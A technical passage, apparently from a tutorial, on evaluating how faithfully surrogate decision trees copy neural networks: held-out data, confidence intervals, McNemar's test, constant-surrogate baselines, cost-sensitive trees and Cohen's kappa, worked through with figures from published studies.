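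It also helps to record the network's output wherever the two models disagree. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that forecast changes in the dollar-German mark exchange rate. He reduced its forecasts to "up" and "down", and the tree agreed with the network on only about 80% of days. Yet simulated trading on the tree's forecasts earned almost the same profit as trading on the network's. Craven's explanation is that most of the network's forecasts were close to zero, where a tiny change turns "up" into "down", while the tree reproduced the larger movements. The trading test covered only 216 days, so the similar profits may be partly due to luck.

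He found clearer evidence in a network that controlled lifts. The network estimated the value of stopping at a floor and the value of continuing, then took the action with the higher value. Nearly all the disagreements with TREPAN's tree occurred where the two values were about equal. Disagreements where one value was much higher would worry an engineer much more.

### Holding out data from both models

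The cases used to measure agreement should be new to the surrogate. Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints*, explain why with an extreme surrogate, a lookup table that stores every person in the training data together with the model's label. The table always agrees with the model on the training data because it repeats the stored labels, even though it has captured no pattern behind them. A new person matches no entry, so the table gives a default label and agrees with the model only if the model happens to give the same one.

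A decision tree with a separate leaf for every training case has the same fault, and smaller trees can have it to a lesser degree. When Craven ran TREPAN without queries on the heart-disease and promoter data, the trees often agreed less with the network on test cases as they grew.

The cases should also be new to the network. A large network can memorise unusual training cases, including patients whose records contain a wrong diagnosis, and a small tree may not be able to reproduce those labels. But the network may also give clear-cut answers on cases it has learned well, and those answers are easy to copy. So agreement on the network's training data can differ from agreement on the patients it is later used on.

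Choosing the size of the tree requires a third set of data. Craven set aside a tenth of the training data, measured each successive tree's agreement with the network on it, and kept the tree that agreed most. He then measured that tree's agreement on the test set. If he had used the test set to choose the tree, its score would have been too high, because the tree that scores best out of thirty on any one set of cases does so partly by luck.

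A random split can produce test cases that closely resemble the training cases. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) describes this problem in a surrogate for a simulator of the human body. The simulation runs came in sequences in which each run differed from the previous one in only one of seven inputs, so a run left out for testing almost always had a nearly identical run in the training data. For the three blood-gas outputs, holding out individual runs gave scores 0.08 to 0.09 higher than holding out whole sequences. For an output that depended almost entirely on one input, the difference was only 0.0003. Craven also kept related cases together when splitting the protein-coding data, by putting DNA from the same gene, or from similar genes, in the same part. A hospital should likewise put all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split.

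### Choosing the evaluation distribution

An agreement rate is an average over a population of inputs, called the evaluation distribution. The same tree can have different agreement rates on real test cases and on generated inputs. TREPAN had learned partly from artificial cases, but Craven measured agreement on real ones because he wanted each kind of input to count as often as it occurs in practice. Bastani and colleagues did the same.

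In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) copied random forests (models made of many decision trees) trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. Agreement was between 0.99 and 1.00 on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, and between 0.98 and 1.00 on real test cases. The choice of inputs hardly mattered here, but the copies were almost perfect, which left little room for a difference. A tree limited to a dozen questions has to disagree with the model somewhere, and its agreement rate depends on how many of the evaluation cases fall there.

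Generated inputs may not be possible. Burger added random noise to records from a US census data set, as some explanation methods do, and found that 72.9% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint. Most of these impossible records had a negative capital gain or capital loss. Both values are zero for most people, so symmetrical noise makes each of them negative half the time, and at least one of them negative three quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, producing impossible records 73.2% of the time. Burger studied local surrogates, but a global surrogate tested on such records would have the same problem. If it agreed with the network on 95% of the possible records and 75% of the impossible ones, its overall agreement rate would be about 80%, well below its rate on the possible records.

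Generated inputs are the right choice when an engineer wants to know how a network behaves under rare combinations of conditions that may not appear in the test data. The population in use can also change. Craven built the tree for the lift network from simulated traffic that only went down. The tree agreed with the network in 89.4% of situations in new traffic of that kind, in 90.8% with some upward traffic, and in 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic. It had only four questions, so agreement stayed stable without a large tree covering every situation. Someone who measures agreement on several populations should report each figure separately, since an average would depend on how many cases came from each. Agreement can also vary between groups within one population, which a later section covers.

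### Reporting the size of the tree

A larger tree can match the network better but is harder to read, so the agreement rate should be reported with the tree's size. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe an example tree with 0.92 agreement, seven leaves and a depth of five.

A graph of agreement against tree size is better than a single agreement rate and tree size, because it shows how much agreement a larger tree adds. In Craven's experiments, agreement on the word-stress task kept rising as the tree grew, so a reader willing to study a larger tree would get a better copy of the network. For the exchange-rate network, the first question brought agreement to nearly 80% and the next thirty added almost nothing, so a reader would lose little by stopping after the first.

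The number of questions can be a poor guide to how hard a tree is to read. Craven prints a typical tree for the protein-coding task that has two questions. The first is whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, each about the presence or absence of a three-letter DNA word. The second is whether at least 14 of another 28 hold. For trees like this, a size report should include the number of conditions, here 41, as well as the number of questions.

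### How precise the agreement rate is

A surrogate that agrees with the network on 188 of 200 test cases has an agreement rate of 94%, but another 200 cases would probably give a slightly different figure. If $p$ is the agreement rate and $n$ the number of independent test cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 94% agreement on 200 cases, this gives $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.94 \times 0.06 / 200} = 0.033$. The interval is 94% plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, or roughly 91% to 97%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. A margin of one point at this level of agreement requires about 2,170 cases. Collecting that many need not be difficult, because measuring a surrogate's agreement doesn't require confirmed diagnoses.

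The formula becomes unreliable when agreement is close to 100%. If the models agree on all 1,000 test cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though disagreement were impossible. It is better to calculate the largest disagreement rate that could plausibly have produced this result. If the true rate is $d$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 1,000 independent cases is $(1-d)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $d = 0.003$, so we can say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on at most about 0.3% of the population. When there are no disagreements, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. In a hospital with fifty thousand patient records, a rate of 0.3% would mean that the models label 150 patients differently.

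Craven and Shavlik give no intervals for their agreement rates. Treating all the test cases for a data set as a single sample gives margins of error of about 2.7 points for heart disease, 3.2 for promoters, 0.4 for protein coding and 1.9 for voting. The difference between 94.1% for heart disease and 95.9% for voting could therefore easily be due to chance. These margins apply to the average over the ten trees from cross-validation, but a doctor would read only one tree. Each heart-disease tree was tested on only about 30 patients, so its own margin is more than 8 points.

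The interval accounts for the choice of test cases but not for how the tree varies between extractions. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 queries per split, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes tested the same condition, and even with 20,000 queries, only 67% did. A reader who wants to draw conclusions from a particular condition should extract the tree several times and check whether that condition recurs.

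### Comparing two surrogates of the same network

Suppose tree A agrees with the network on 94% of 200 test cases and tree B on 90% of the same cases. The separate intervals, 94 ± 3.3 and 90 ± 4.2, overlap, which might suggest that the difference is chance. But this comparison ignores the fact that both trees faced the same cases. McNemar's test uses that information. Craven applies it to accuracy, and it works for agreement if one puts the network's label in place of the true label. Here is one way the 200 cases could turn out:

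| | B agrees with network | B disagrees with network |
|---|---|---|
| **A agrees with network** | 178 | 10 |
| **A disagrees with network** | 2 | 10 |

The 178 cases that both trees copy correctly and the 10 that both get wrong do not help to choose between them. Only the other 12 do. If the trees were equally faithful, these should divide about evenly, but A is the better copy in 10 of them and B in 2. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ for these two counts, the version of the test in Craven's thesis is

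$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B + 1} = \frac{(10-2)^2}{13} = 4.9$$

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so A is significantly more faithful than B. Now suppose that the agreement rates are still 94% and 90%, but A alone agrees with the network in 13 cases and B alone in 5. The result is 64/19 = 3.4, which is not significant. The two agreement rates are therefore not enough to tell whether one surrogate is better, and anyone comparing surrogates should also publish the two counts.

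For cross-validation, where each part of the data has its own pair of trees, Craven instead uses a paired t-test to compare the two trees across the parts. He warns that this test can overstate the significance of differences because the samples overlap. McNemar's test on a single held-out set avoids this problem, but its result applies only to the two trees tested, not to the algorithms that produced them.

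## Checking whether a dominant label inflates the agreement rate

Suppose a screening network labels 950 of 1,000 patients "negative" and 50 "positive". A tree with no splits, which labels everyone "negative", agrees with the network on 95% of patients but doesn't show how the network picks out the other 50. This tree is a constant surrogate, which means it always predicts the network's dominant label, the one the network predicts most often.

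Nobody has to build a constant surrogate to know its score. It agrees with the network exactly when the network gives the dominant label, so

$$\text{agreement of the constant surrogate} = \max_k \hat{p}_k$$

where $\hat{p}_k$ is the predicted base rate of label $k$, the share of inputs to which the network gives that label. Dividing the row totals of the agreement table by the number of cases gives these rates.

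The table below compares three surrogates. A is the constant surrogate. B copies the same screening network, finding 30 of its 50 positives and raising 20 false alarms. C copies a different network, which labels 500 patients positive and 500 negative. C disagrees with that network on 20 patients in each group.

| Surrogate | Both positive | Network only | Surrogate only | Both negative | Agreement | Constant surrogate |
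|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 930 | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| C | 480 | 20 | 20 | 480 | 96.0% | 50.0% |

B and C have the same agreement rate, but B misses 40% of the patients its network labels positive, and 40% of its own positive labels are false alarms. For C, both figures are 4%. Cohen's kappa, which the next section explains, is 0 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.92 for C.

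The agreement rate barely separates B from A either. B alone agrees with the network on 30 patients and A alone on 20, so McNemar's test gives about 2.0, short of the 3.84 needed for significance. Yet B has clearly learned something about the network, because its 50 positives include 30 of the network's positives, and a random 50 would include only two or three.

### Taking the baseline from the network's labels

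The baseline depends on how often the network gives each label, which can differ from how often the label is true. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill but the network labels only 50 positive. The constant surrogate is 90% accurate but agrees with the network on 95% of patients. Someone who took the baseline from the true diagnoses would think a tree with 93% agreement was three points better than the constant surrogate, when it is two points worse.

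The share of cases that the network assigns to a label differs from the label's true share by at most the network's error rate, because only misclassified cases change the share. For a network that is 97% accurate, the baseline estimated from the diagnoses is therefore within three points of the actual baseline. That may be too rough, since B beats its baseline by only one point.

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains an image network's decisions about one class at a time with a scorecard, which awards points when certain parts cover enough of the picture. Among roughly 4,000 test images, the network labelled only 64 as beagles and 56 as school buses. A scorecard that rejected every image would therefore have agreed with the network about 98% of the time.

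The researchers instead reported the average of the agreement rates on the network's positives and negatives. A surrogate that always predicts the same label scores 50% on this measure. Their scorecards averaged 98.4% over twenty randomly chosen classes, but most of the negatives were easy. When the negatives came from the five classes closest to the target in the network's final layer, the score fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. Many easy cases can therefore inflate a surrogate's score even when the two labels count equally.

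### Constant surrogates as a check on published results

Ramon and colleagues' study of metafeatures shows how much the baseline can change the interpretation of a results table. They report the true share of positives in each data set, but not the share predicted by the logistic regressions that their trees copy. Their method makes the two shares nearly equal by setting each model's threshold so that it labels as many cases positive as there are positives in the training data.

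Recall divided by precision gives the share of cases the model labels positive divided by the share that really are positive. Recall is the number of positives the model gets right divided by the number of real positives, and precision is that same number divided by the number of cases it labels positive. On 20news, a collection of news posts in which the model looks for posts about atheism, the ratio is 60.03/59.84 = 1.003. On Flickr, where it predicts which pictures will attract many comments, the ratio is 76.15/76.02 = 1.002. The predicted shares are therefore close to the true shares of 4.24% and 36.91%, which gives baseline agreement rates of about 95.8% and 63.1% for a surrogate that labels every case negative.

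The next table shows the same calculation for eight of the data sets. It leaves out Libimseti, whose published figures contradict one another. Gains are in percentage points above the constant surrogate, and all other figures are percentages.

| Data set | Constant surrogate | Tree from individual inputs | Gain | Tree from NMF metafeatures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news | 95.76 | 96.38 | 0.62 | 96.11 | 0.35 |
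| Airline | 83.86 | 90.53 | 6.67 | 90.79 | 6.93 |
| Yahoomovies | 71.13 | 77.32 | 6.19 | 80.41 | 9.28 |
| Movielens1m | 71.71 | 75.53 | 3.82 | 78.92 | 7.21 |
| Facebook | 67.58 | 75.08 | 7.50 | 81.73 | 14.15 |
| Movielens100 | 71.05 | 72.43 | 1.38 | 75.29 | 4.24 |
| Tafeng | 54.77 | 68.72 | 13.95 | 69.39 | 14.62 |
| Flickr | 63.09 | 63.23 | 0.14 | 83.69 | 20.60 |

These baselines are approximate. For Tafeng, a dataset of supermarket purchases, recall and precision suggest a baseline nearer 58%. For the other datasets, the same check changes the baseline by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

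Among the trees built from individual inputs, the one for 20news has the highest agreement rate but the second-smallest gain. The Tafeng tree has the second-lowest agreement rate and the largest gain, even with the higher baseline. Ranking the trees by raw agreement would mostly reflect how unbalanced their data sets are.

The 20news tree also has an F-score fidelity of only 32.68%. This score combines the share of the model's positives that the tree finds with the share of the tree's positives that the model also labels positive. From this score and the agreement rate, we can estimate the cells of the agreement table. In every 1,000 posts, the model labels about 42 as atheism. The tree finds about 9 of these and adds about 3 false alarms, so it misses nearly four fifths of the posts a reader would want it to explain.

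On Flickr, the tree built from individual inputs has an F-score fidelity of 0.84% and finds roughly 4 in every 1,000 of the pictures that the model labels popular. Its agreement rate of 63.23% therefore overstates how well it copies the model. Ramon and colleagues link its 20-point deficit against the metafeature tree to how little information any single input holds. That is plausible, but comparison with the baseline shows that five levels of individual inputs were too few to copy almost any of the model's behavior.

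A tree can match a constant surrogate's agreement rate without being constant. On Movielens1m, which records the films people watched, the researchers also built a tree from film categories chosen by experts. It agreed with the model on 71.47% of users, no better than a constant surrogate, but had an F-score fidelity of 21.06%. These figures imply that the tree labelled about 8% of users positive and that about half of those labels disagreed with the model, so its false positives cancelled out the gain from its correct ones.

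### Choosing a baseline that is hard enough to beat

Some papers report a baseline, but one that is easy to beat. In another study, Ramon and colleagues predicted personality traits from the bank transactions of 6,408 people. They used random forests to label people "high" on each trait, then extracted rules with three-level trees. Beside each agreement rate they give the score of a random explanation, which labels as many people "high" as the forest does but picks them at random. Its precision equals the share of people the forest labels "high", so readers can also get the constant surrogate's score from the table.

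| Trait | Forest predicts "high" | Random explanation | Constant surrogate | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 29.79% | 58.16% | 70.21% | 79.02% |
| Conscientiousness | 29.09% | 58.74% | 70.91% | 75.82% |
| Extraversion | 33.31% | 55.57% | 66.69% | 78.47% |
| Agreeableness | 26.59% | 60.95% | 73.41% | 81.59% |
| Openness | 31.59% | 56.78% | 68.41% | 72.07% |

Random guessing never beats the constant surrogate, because it sometimes guesses the rarer label, which is less likely to match. The rules for openness beat random guessing by 15 points but beat the constant surrogate by less than 4. Ramon and colleagues write that the rules and the forests "substantially overlap", which is a fair description for extraversion but overstates the overlap for openness.

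The lookup table from the same study has no entries for new people, so it labels all of them negative and becomes a constant surrogate on test data. Its agreement there is low, as the researchers expect, only when neither label dominates. It would agree with the forest on 73% of new people for agreeableness, and a similar table for 20news would reach about 96% agreement. Testing on held-out data therefore doesn't expose an uninformative surrogate when one label is common enough.

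Researchers who correct for unbalanced classes when they measure accuracy don't always do so for fidelity. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts rules from tree ensembles, gives every class equal weight when measuring accuracy but measures fidelity as the plain share of matching labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites work that calculates fidelity separately for each class when the data are unbalanced.

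### How tuning on agreement favours near-constant trees

A dominant label can also affect which surrogate a researcher selects. In the metafeatures study, Ramon and colleagues chose the depth of each tree by its agreement on validation data. They note in a footnote that they could have used F-score fidelity for 20news but kept agreement for simplicity.

An ordinary tree gives each leaf the label that most of its training cases have. Suppose a question isolates a group of patients, and the screening network labels 40% of them positive. That is eight times the overall rate, so the question separates patients in a way that matters for understanding the network. The leaf is still labelled "negative", because that label matches the network on 60 of every 100 patients, while "positive" would match on only 40. If the leaf's parent was also labelled "negative", adding the question changes neither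 the tree's answers nor its agreement rate.

Selecting among finished trees by agreement rate has the same bias. Suppose a deeper tree finds 40 of the screening network's 50 positives and raises 45 false alarms. It disagrees with the network on 10 + 45 = 55 patients, so its agreement rate is 94.5%. Someone choosing by agreement rate would prefer surrogate A, which has no questions, to this tree, which finds 80% of the positives.

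On 20news, agreement hardly rose as the trees grew. Ramon and colleagues suggest that a very simple tree will do where the curve is flat, but add that label imbalance may explain the flatness on 20news. Imbalance is the better explanation, because a tree with no questions (the constant surrogate) already reaches 95.8% agreement, which leaves only 4.2 points for any tree to gain. The choice of depth also depends on very few posts. The validation set holds about 3,000, so a lead of 0.6 points over the constant surrogate amounts to about 19 posts.

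Software can build this preference into its defaults. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool that approximates a model with a weighted vote of one-question trees and preselects the surrogate with the highest agreement and the lowest complexity. In the paper's breast-cancer example, three such trees agree with the model on more than 97% of cases. About two thirds of the tumours in that data set are benign, so this score is far above what a constant surrogate could reach, and the default does little harm. On data like 20news, the default could easily pick a surrogate that misses most cases of the rare label.

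### Making the rare label count for more

One remedy is to extract rules only for the rare label, as *TE2Rules* (Lal, Chen and Mithal, 2022) does. The researchers compared it with two existing methods of explaining tree ensembles, using data about criminal defendants, bank customers and incomes. All three methods had very high overall agreement, but the existing two did poorly on the cases that the ensemble labelled positive, the rarer label in all three data sets, because most of their rules covered the common label. One of them still did worse than TE2Rules on the positives when allowed ten times as many rules.

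TE2Rules searches for rules that predict "positive" and by default keeps those that are right at least 95% of the time. It then picks a small set that covers the ensemble's positives, and any case that no rule covers counts as negative. On the defendants data, ten rules agreed with one ensemble on 94.9% of test cases, including 99.4% of its positives and 91.5% of its negatives. These figures imply that the ensemble labelled about 43% of defendants positive. A surrogate that always predicted "negative" would therefore have scored about 57%, so the rules are a real improvement on it.

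Another remedy keeps both labels but charges more for mistakes on the rare one. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, build a tree in which every mistake has a cost. By default, the cost of giving label $j$ to a case of class $i$ is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{N_i + N_j}{N_i}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of cases in class $i$. Each leaf receives the label with the lowest total cost. For a surrogate, the classes are the network's labels, so for the screening network a missed positive costs 1,000/50 = 20 and a false alarm costs 1,000/950 = 1.05. A leaf becomes "positive" as soon as positives make up more than 5% of it, which is their share of all patients. The leaf with 40% positives now gets the label "positive".

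These costs reverse the earlier choice between trees, making the deeper tree the better one. Its 10 misses and 45 false alarms cost 247, compared with 421 for B's 20 misses and 20 false alarms and 1,000 for surrogate A's 50 misses.

The default can also favor the rare label too much. A tree that finds 48 of the 50 positives but raises 150 false alarms has a total penalty of only 198, lower than any of the others. It labels 198 patients positive, about four times as many as the network does, and its agreement rate is 84.8%. An engineer reading it would conclude that the network raises alarms far more often than it does, which is as much a distortion as ignoring the rare label.

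Kopanja and colleagues tested CORTEX on eight data sets with between 2 and 29 classes, repeating each experiment 100 times. For networks with two hidden layers, CORTEX produced between 10 and 53 rules on average, while C4.5-PANE, an older method, produced between 205 and 1,618. CORTEX agreed with the network more often than C4.5-PANE on three data sets and less often on five. On a wine data set, CORTEX reached 85.7% agreement with 22 rules, while C4.5-PANE reached 93.7% with 805. On a waveform data set, CORTEX reached 88.8% with 53 rules, while C4.5-PANE reached 79.4% with 1,434.

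The shorter rule sets are a clear achievement, but the agreement rates are less trustworthy. The researchers fitted the surrogates to the network's labels on the test data and apparently scored them on the same data. An ordinary class-weighted tree scored exactly 100% on every data set, as a tree that had memorised the cases would. They also report only the overall agreement rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the costs make CORTEX better at copying the network's rare labels, which is the main reason to use costs.

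### When the raw rate is the right measure

Surrogate B's 96% agreement rate is correct. If the next 1,000 patients resemble the last, someone who uses either B or C to predict the network's labels will get 40 of them wrong. If every wrong prediction does the same harm, B and C are equally safe to use, and correcting for the dominant label doesn't change that. Burger draws a related distinction between a fidelity loss, which measures disagreement directly, and a skill score, which needs another predictor for comparison.

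Kopanja, Savić and Longo point out in a follow-up paper, *Enhancing Cost-Sensitive Tree-Based XAI Surrogate Method*, that when all misclassifications have equal costs, minimising cost is the same as minimising the error rate. They regard the result as inappropriate because it favours the majority class. But the equivalence is also a good defence of the raw agreement rate, because if the costs really are equal, a tree that favours the majority class does what its user needs.

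The agreement rate favours B because it counts misses and false alarms equally, but it is a strong assumption that they do equal harm. Compared with B, the deeper tree misses 10 fewer of the network's positives and raises 25 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. An engineer who wants to know when the network flags a patient would probably accept the extra false alarms.

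The defence also requires the mix of labels to stay the same. Suppose a hospital moves B and C to a clinic where their networks label half the patients positive, and each surrogate copies each label as well as before. B still matches 60% of the positives and 97.9% of the negatives, so its agreement rate falls to about 79%, while C's stays at 96%.

Even in a stable population, the surrogate's rules may contribute little to a low rate of wrong predictions. Someone who knows only that the network usually outputs "negative" can already predict its label correctly for 950 of 1,000 patients. Studying B's rules raises this to 960. For a reader who wants to understand the network, ten more patients is a small gain, and the 96% agreement rate alone doesn't show how small.

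### More than two labels

With many labels, the constant surrogate's agreement rate is still the share of inputs that get the network's most common prediction, but this share is often low. For a network that recognises 26 letters and predicts each equally often, it is 1/26, or 3.8%. Almost any surrogate beats that, so the comparison no longer protects against a surrogate that ignores several rare labels.

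Suppose a network chooses among ten diagnoses. It gives the three most common to 40%, 30% and 20% of patients, and the other seven to the remaining 10%. A surrogate that gives only the three common diagnoses, and copies those perfectly, agrees with the network on 90% of patients. A constant surrogate, which always gives the most common diagnosis, agrees on only 40%. The first surrogate looks excellent by comparison, even though it has no rule for seven of the ten diagnoses.

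A tree must omit some labels if it has fewer leaves than the network has labels. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight leaves, so it can give at most eight labels, and its agreement rate cannot exceed the sum of the network's eight largest base rates. In experiments by Kopanja and colleagues, an older method, RxREN, produced fewer than two rules on average for the wine data, which have seven classes, and still agreed with the network on 47% of cases.

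Never predicting a label is a fault in the surrogate only if the network predicts that label. A network trained on unbalanced data may never predict the rarest classes, and a faithful surrogate shouldn't either. Listing how often each model predicts each label shows which labels the network predicts but the surrogate never does.

The raw rate also counts all mismatches equally, although confusing two similar diagnoses may mislead a reader less than confusing two unrelated ones. In their follow-up, Kopanja and colleagues tried penalties that grow with the distance between the centres of the two classes. The best penalties varied between data sets.

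Checking a many-label network one label at a time brings back a dominant label. With 26 equally common letters, the answer to "is this an A?" is "no" 96.2% of the time, so an empty rule set for the letter A agrees with the network on 96.2% of cases. A similar imbalance can arise inside an extraction method. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how rules for 26 letters pass through intermediate steps. At each step, a tree learner has to predict whether a particular condition holds. As the number of labels grows, fewer cases satisfy each condition, so the learner's task becomes very unbalanced. Giving the rarer answer more weight helped only slightly.

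## Correcting for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two models that both answer "no" most of the time will agree on most cases, even if their answers are unrelated. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare two people who sort the same cases into categories, such as two doctors diagnosing the same patients. It measures how much more often two models agree than they would if each kept its label frequencies but assigned its labels to cases at random.

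### From the agreement table to kappa

Surrogate B and the screening network it copies each label 50 of 1,000 patients positive. Suppose we shuffle B's labels at random among the patients. On average, 5% of the network's 50 positives (2.5 patients) get a positive label from the shuffle, and 95% of its 950 negatives (902.5 patients) get a negative one. The shuffled labels therefore match the network's on an average of 905 patients, which is the chance agreement. B's real labels match on 960 patients, 55 more than chance, and a perfect copy would match on all 1,000, 95 more than chance. Kappa is the ratio of these two differences, 55/95 = 0.58.

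In general, let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the cells of the agreement table (both positive, network only, surrogate only, both negative) and $n$ their sum. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the chance agreement. Then

$$p_e = \frac{a+b}{n}\cdot\frac{a+c}{n} + \frac{c+d}{n}\cdot\frac{b+d}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate that does no better than its own shuffled labels, and negative for one that does worse. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives another useful form:

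$$1-\kappa = \frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e}$$

B disagrees with the network on 40 patients, compared with the 95 expected if its labels were shuffled, so its disagreement is 58% below chance. C also disagrees on 40, but shuffling its labels would produce 500 disagreements, so its disagreement is 92% below chance.

The next table adds two trees from the previous section, the deeper tree and the one that raises 150 false alarms (the "alarm-prone tree"). Both copy the same screening network that A and B do.

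| Surrogate | Network's positives found | False alarms | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (constant) | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| B | 30 of 50 | 20 | 96.0% | 90.5% | 0.58 |
| Deeper tree | 40 of 50 | 45 | 94.5% | 87.4% | 0.57 |
| Alarm-prone tree | 48 of 50 | 150 | 84.8% | 77.2% | 0.33 |
| C (different network) | 480 of 500 | 20 | 96.0% | 50.0% | 0.92 |

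Raw agreement ranks A above the deeper tree, and the default misclassification costs rank the alarm-prone tree above all the others. Kappa avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't settle the choice between B and the deeper tree, whose scores are almost equal.

A surrogate can have a positive kappa even if it agrees with the network less often than the constant surrogate A does. The deeper tree agrees slightly less often than A, but its kappa is well above 0 because kappa compares each surrogate with its own shuffled labels, which can never match the network more often than A does.

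Cohen described kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration", but the phrase "chance agreement" has drawn criticism. In AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a book chapter, the statistician Kilem Gwet argues that the formula for $p_e$ gives a probability of agreement only if the two raters' labels are independent, and that otherwise $p_e$ has no particular meaning. He is right that $p_e$ doesn't count lucky matches. There are none to count here, because a trained network and a finished tree don't guess. But a surrogate's kappa only needs a baseline, and the agreement expected after shuffling the labels is a good one even when neither model guesses.

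### Reconstructing kappa from published figures

Kappa is not an established measure of a surrogate's fidelity. Munoz and colleagues use the raw agreement rate, Bastani and colleagues use the F-score, and Ramon and colleagues report both. Few studies, if any, report kappa between a neural network and a surrogate extracted from it. The study of personality traits in the previous section gives a score for a random explanation but not kappa. The random explanation labels as many people "high" as the forest does, so its score is the chance agreement for any surrogate with the forest's label frequencies. If the extracted rules have those frequencies, their kappa is about 0.35 for openness and 0.52 for extraversion.

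In the closest precedent, *Model family selection for classification using Neural Decision Trees*, Mérida Montes de Oca, Kalogeratos and Mougeot (2020) translated a decision tree into a neural network whose starting weights encode the tree's questions, then trained the network further. They used kappa to measure how far the trained network had moved from the tree. Mean kappa over 30 random splits ranged from 0.448 on a medical data set of 152 cases to 0.967 on a data set about mushrooms. The low value is imprecise because each test set held only about 38 cases and kappa varied widely between runs. These results show that kappa can be used to compare a tree with a network, but they don't measure how well trees copy networks, because here the network was built from the tree.

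Readers usually have to calculate kappa for a published surrogate themselves. With two labels, they can do this from the agreement rate, the F-score fidelity and the predicted base rate. Ramon and colleagues' 20news tree, built from individual words, has an agreement rate of 96.38% and an F-score fidelity of 32.68%, and the model it copies labels about 4.24% of posts as atheism. The cells below are percentages of all posts.

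1. The models disagree on $b + c = 100 - 96.38 = 3.62$.
2. The F-score is $F = 2a/(2a+b+c)$, so $a = \dfrac{F(b+c)}{2(1-F)} = \dfrac{0.3268 \times 3.62}{2 \times 0.6732} = 0.879$.
3. The model's positives add up to 4.24, so $b = 4.24 - 0.879 = 3.361$. That leaves $c = 3.62 - 3.361 = 0.259$.
4. The tree labels $a + c = 1.138$ as atheism.
5. Chance agreement is $0.0424 \times 0.01138 + 0.9576 \times 0.98862 = 0.9472$.
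6. Kappa is $(0.9638 - 0.9472)/(1 - 0.9472) = 0.31$.

The result is approximate because the published figures are averages over five splits of the data, and a kappa calculated from averages isn't exactly the average of five kappas. The base rate matters much less, since any value from 4.0% to 4.4% gives a kappa between 0.31 and 0.32.

The same steps give kappas for other trees in the study:

| Data set | Tree built from | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
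|---|---|---|---|
| 20news | Individual inputs | 96.4% | 0.31 |
| Flickr | NMF metafeatures | 83.7% | 0.65 |
| Facebook | NMF metafeatures | 81.7% | 0.56 |
| Tafeng | Individual inputs | 68.7% | 0.35 |
| Flickr | Individual inputs | 63.2% | 0.01 |

The 20news tree has by far the highest agreement rate but the second-lowest kappa. The Tafeng tree has about the same kappa, although its agreement rate is 28 percentage points lower.

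These kappas are estimates, but a reversal also appears in a study that publishes its full agreement tables, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026). The study compared two automatic classifiers, neither of them a surrogate for the other. Both judged whether language models that had changed their answers to follow a planted hint acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning. One classifier was a pipeline of text patterns and three language models, and the other was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.

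| Type of hint | Both "yes" | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Both "no" | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unethical" | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 82.3% | 72.5% | 0.35 |
| "Grader" | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 80.8% | 67.0% | 0.42 |

The classifiers agree more often on "unethical" hints than on "grader" hints but have a lower kappa, because both answer "yes" more often and so would match more often by chance. The two hint types differ most on the rarer answer, "no". When Sonnet answers "no", the pipeline agrees 35% of the time for "unethical" hints and 50% of the time for "grader" hints. But the difference in kappa is only just larger than sampling error would explain, since each kappa has a standard error of about 0.02, and the cases aren't fully independent because all twelve language models answered the same questions.

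### More than two labels

With any number of labels, chance agreement is the sum over all labels of the network's frequency times the surrogate's:

$$p_e = \sum_k \hat{p}_k\,\hat{q}_k$$

Here $\hat{p}_k$ is the share of cases to which the network gives label $k$, and $\hat{q}_k$ is the surrogate's share. The formula for kappa stays the same. In an example from AgreeStat's chapter, two diagnostic methods sort 223 psychiatric patients into four groups: schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and other. The methods agree on 131 patients, or 58.7%. Multiplying the two methods' shares for each diagnosis and adding the products gives a chance agreement of 27.4%, so kappa is 0.313/0.726 = 0.43.

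The correction shrinks when there are more labels and they are more evenly distributed. If a network predicts each of 26 letters equally often, chance agreement is 1/26, and a surrogate with 90% agreement has a kappa of 0.896.

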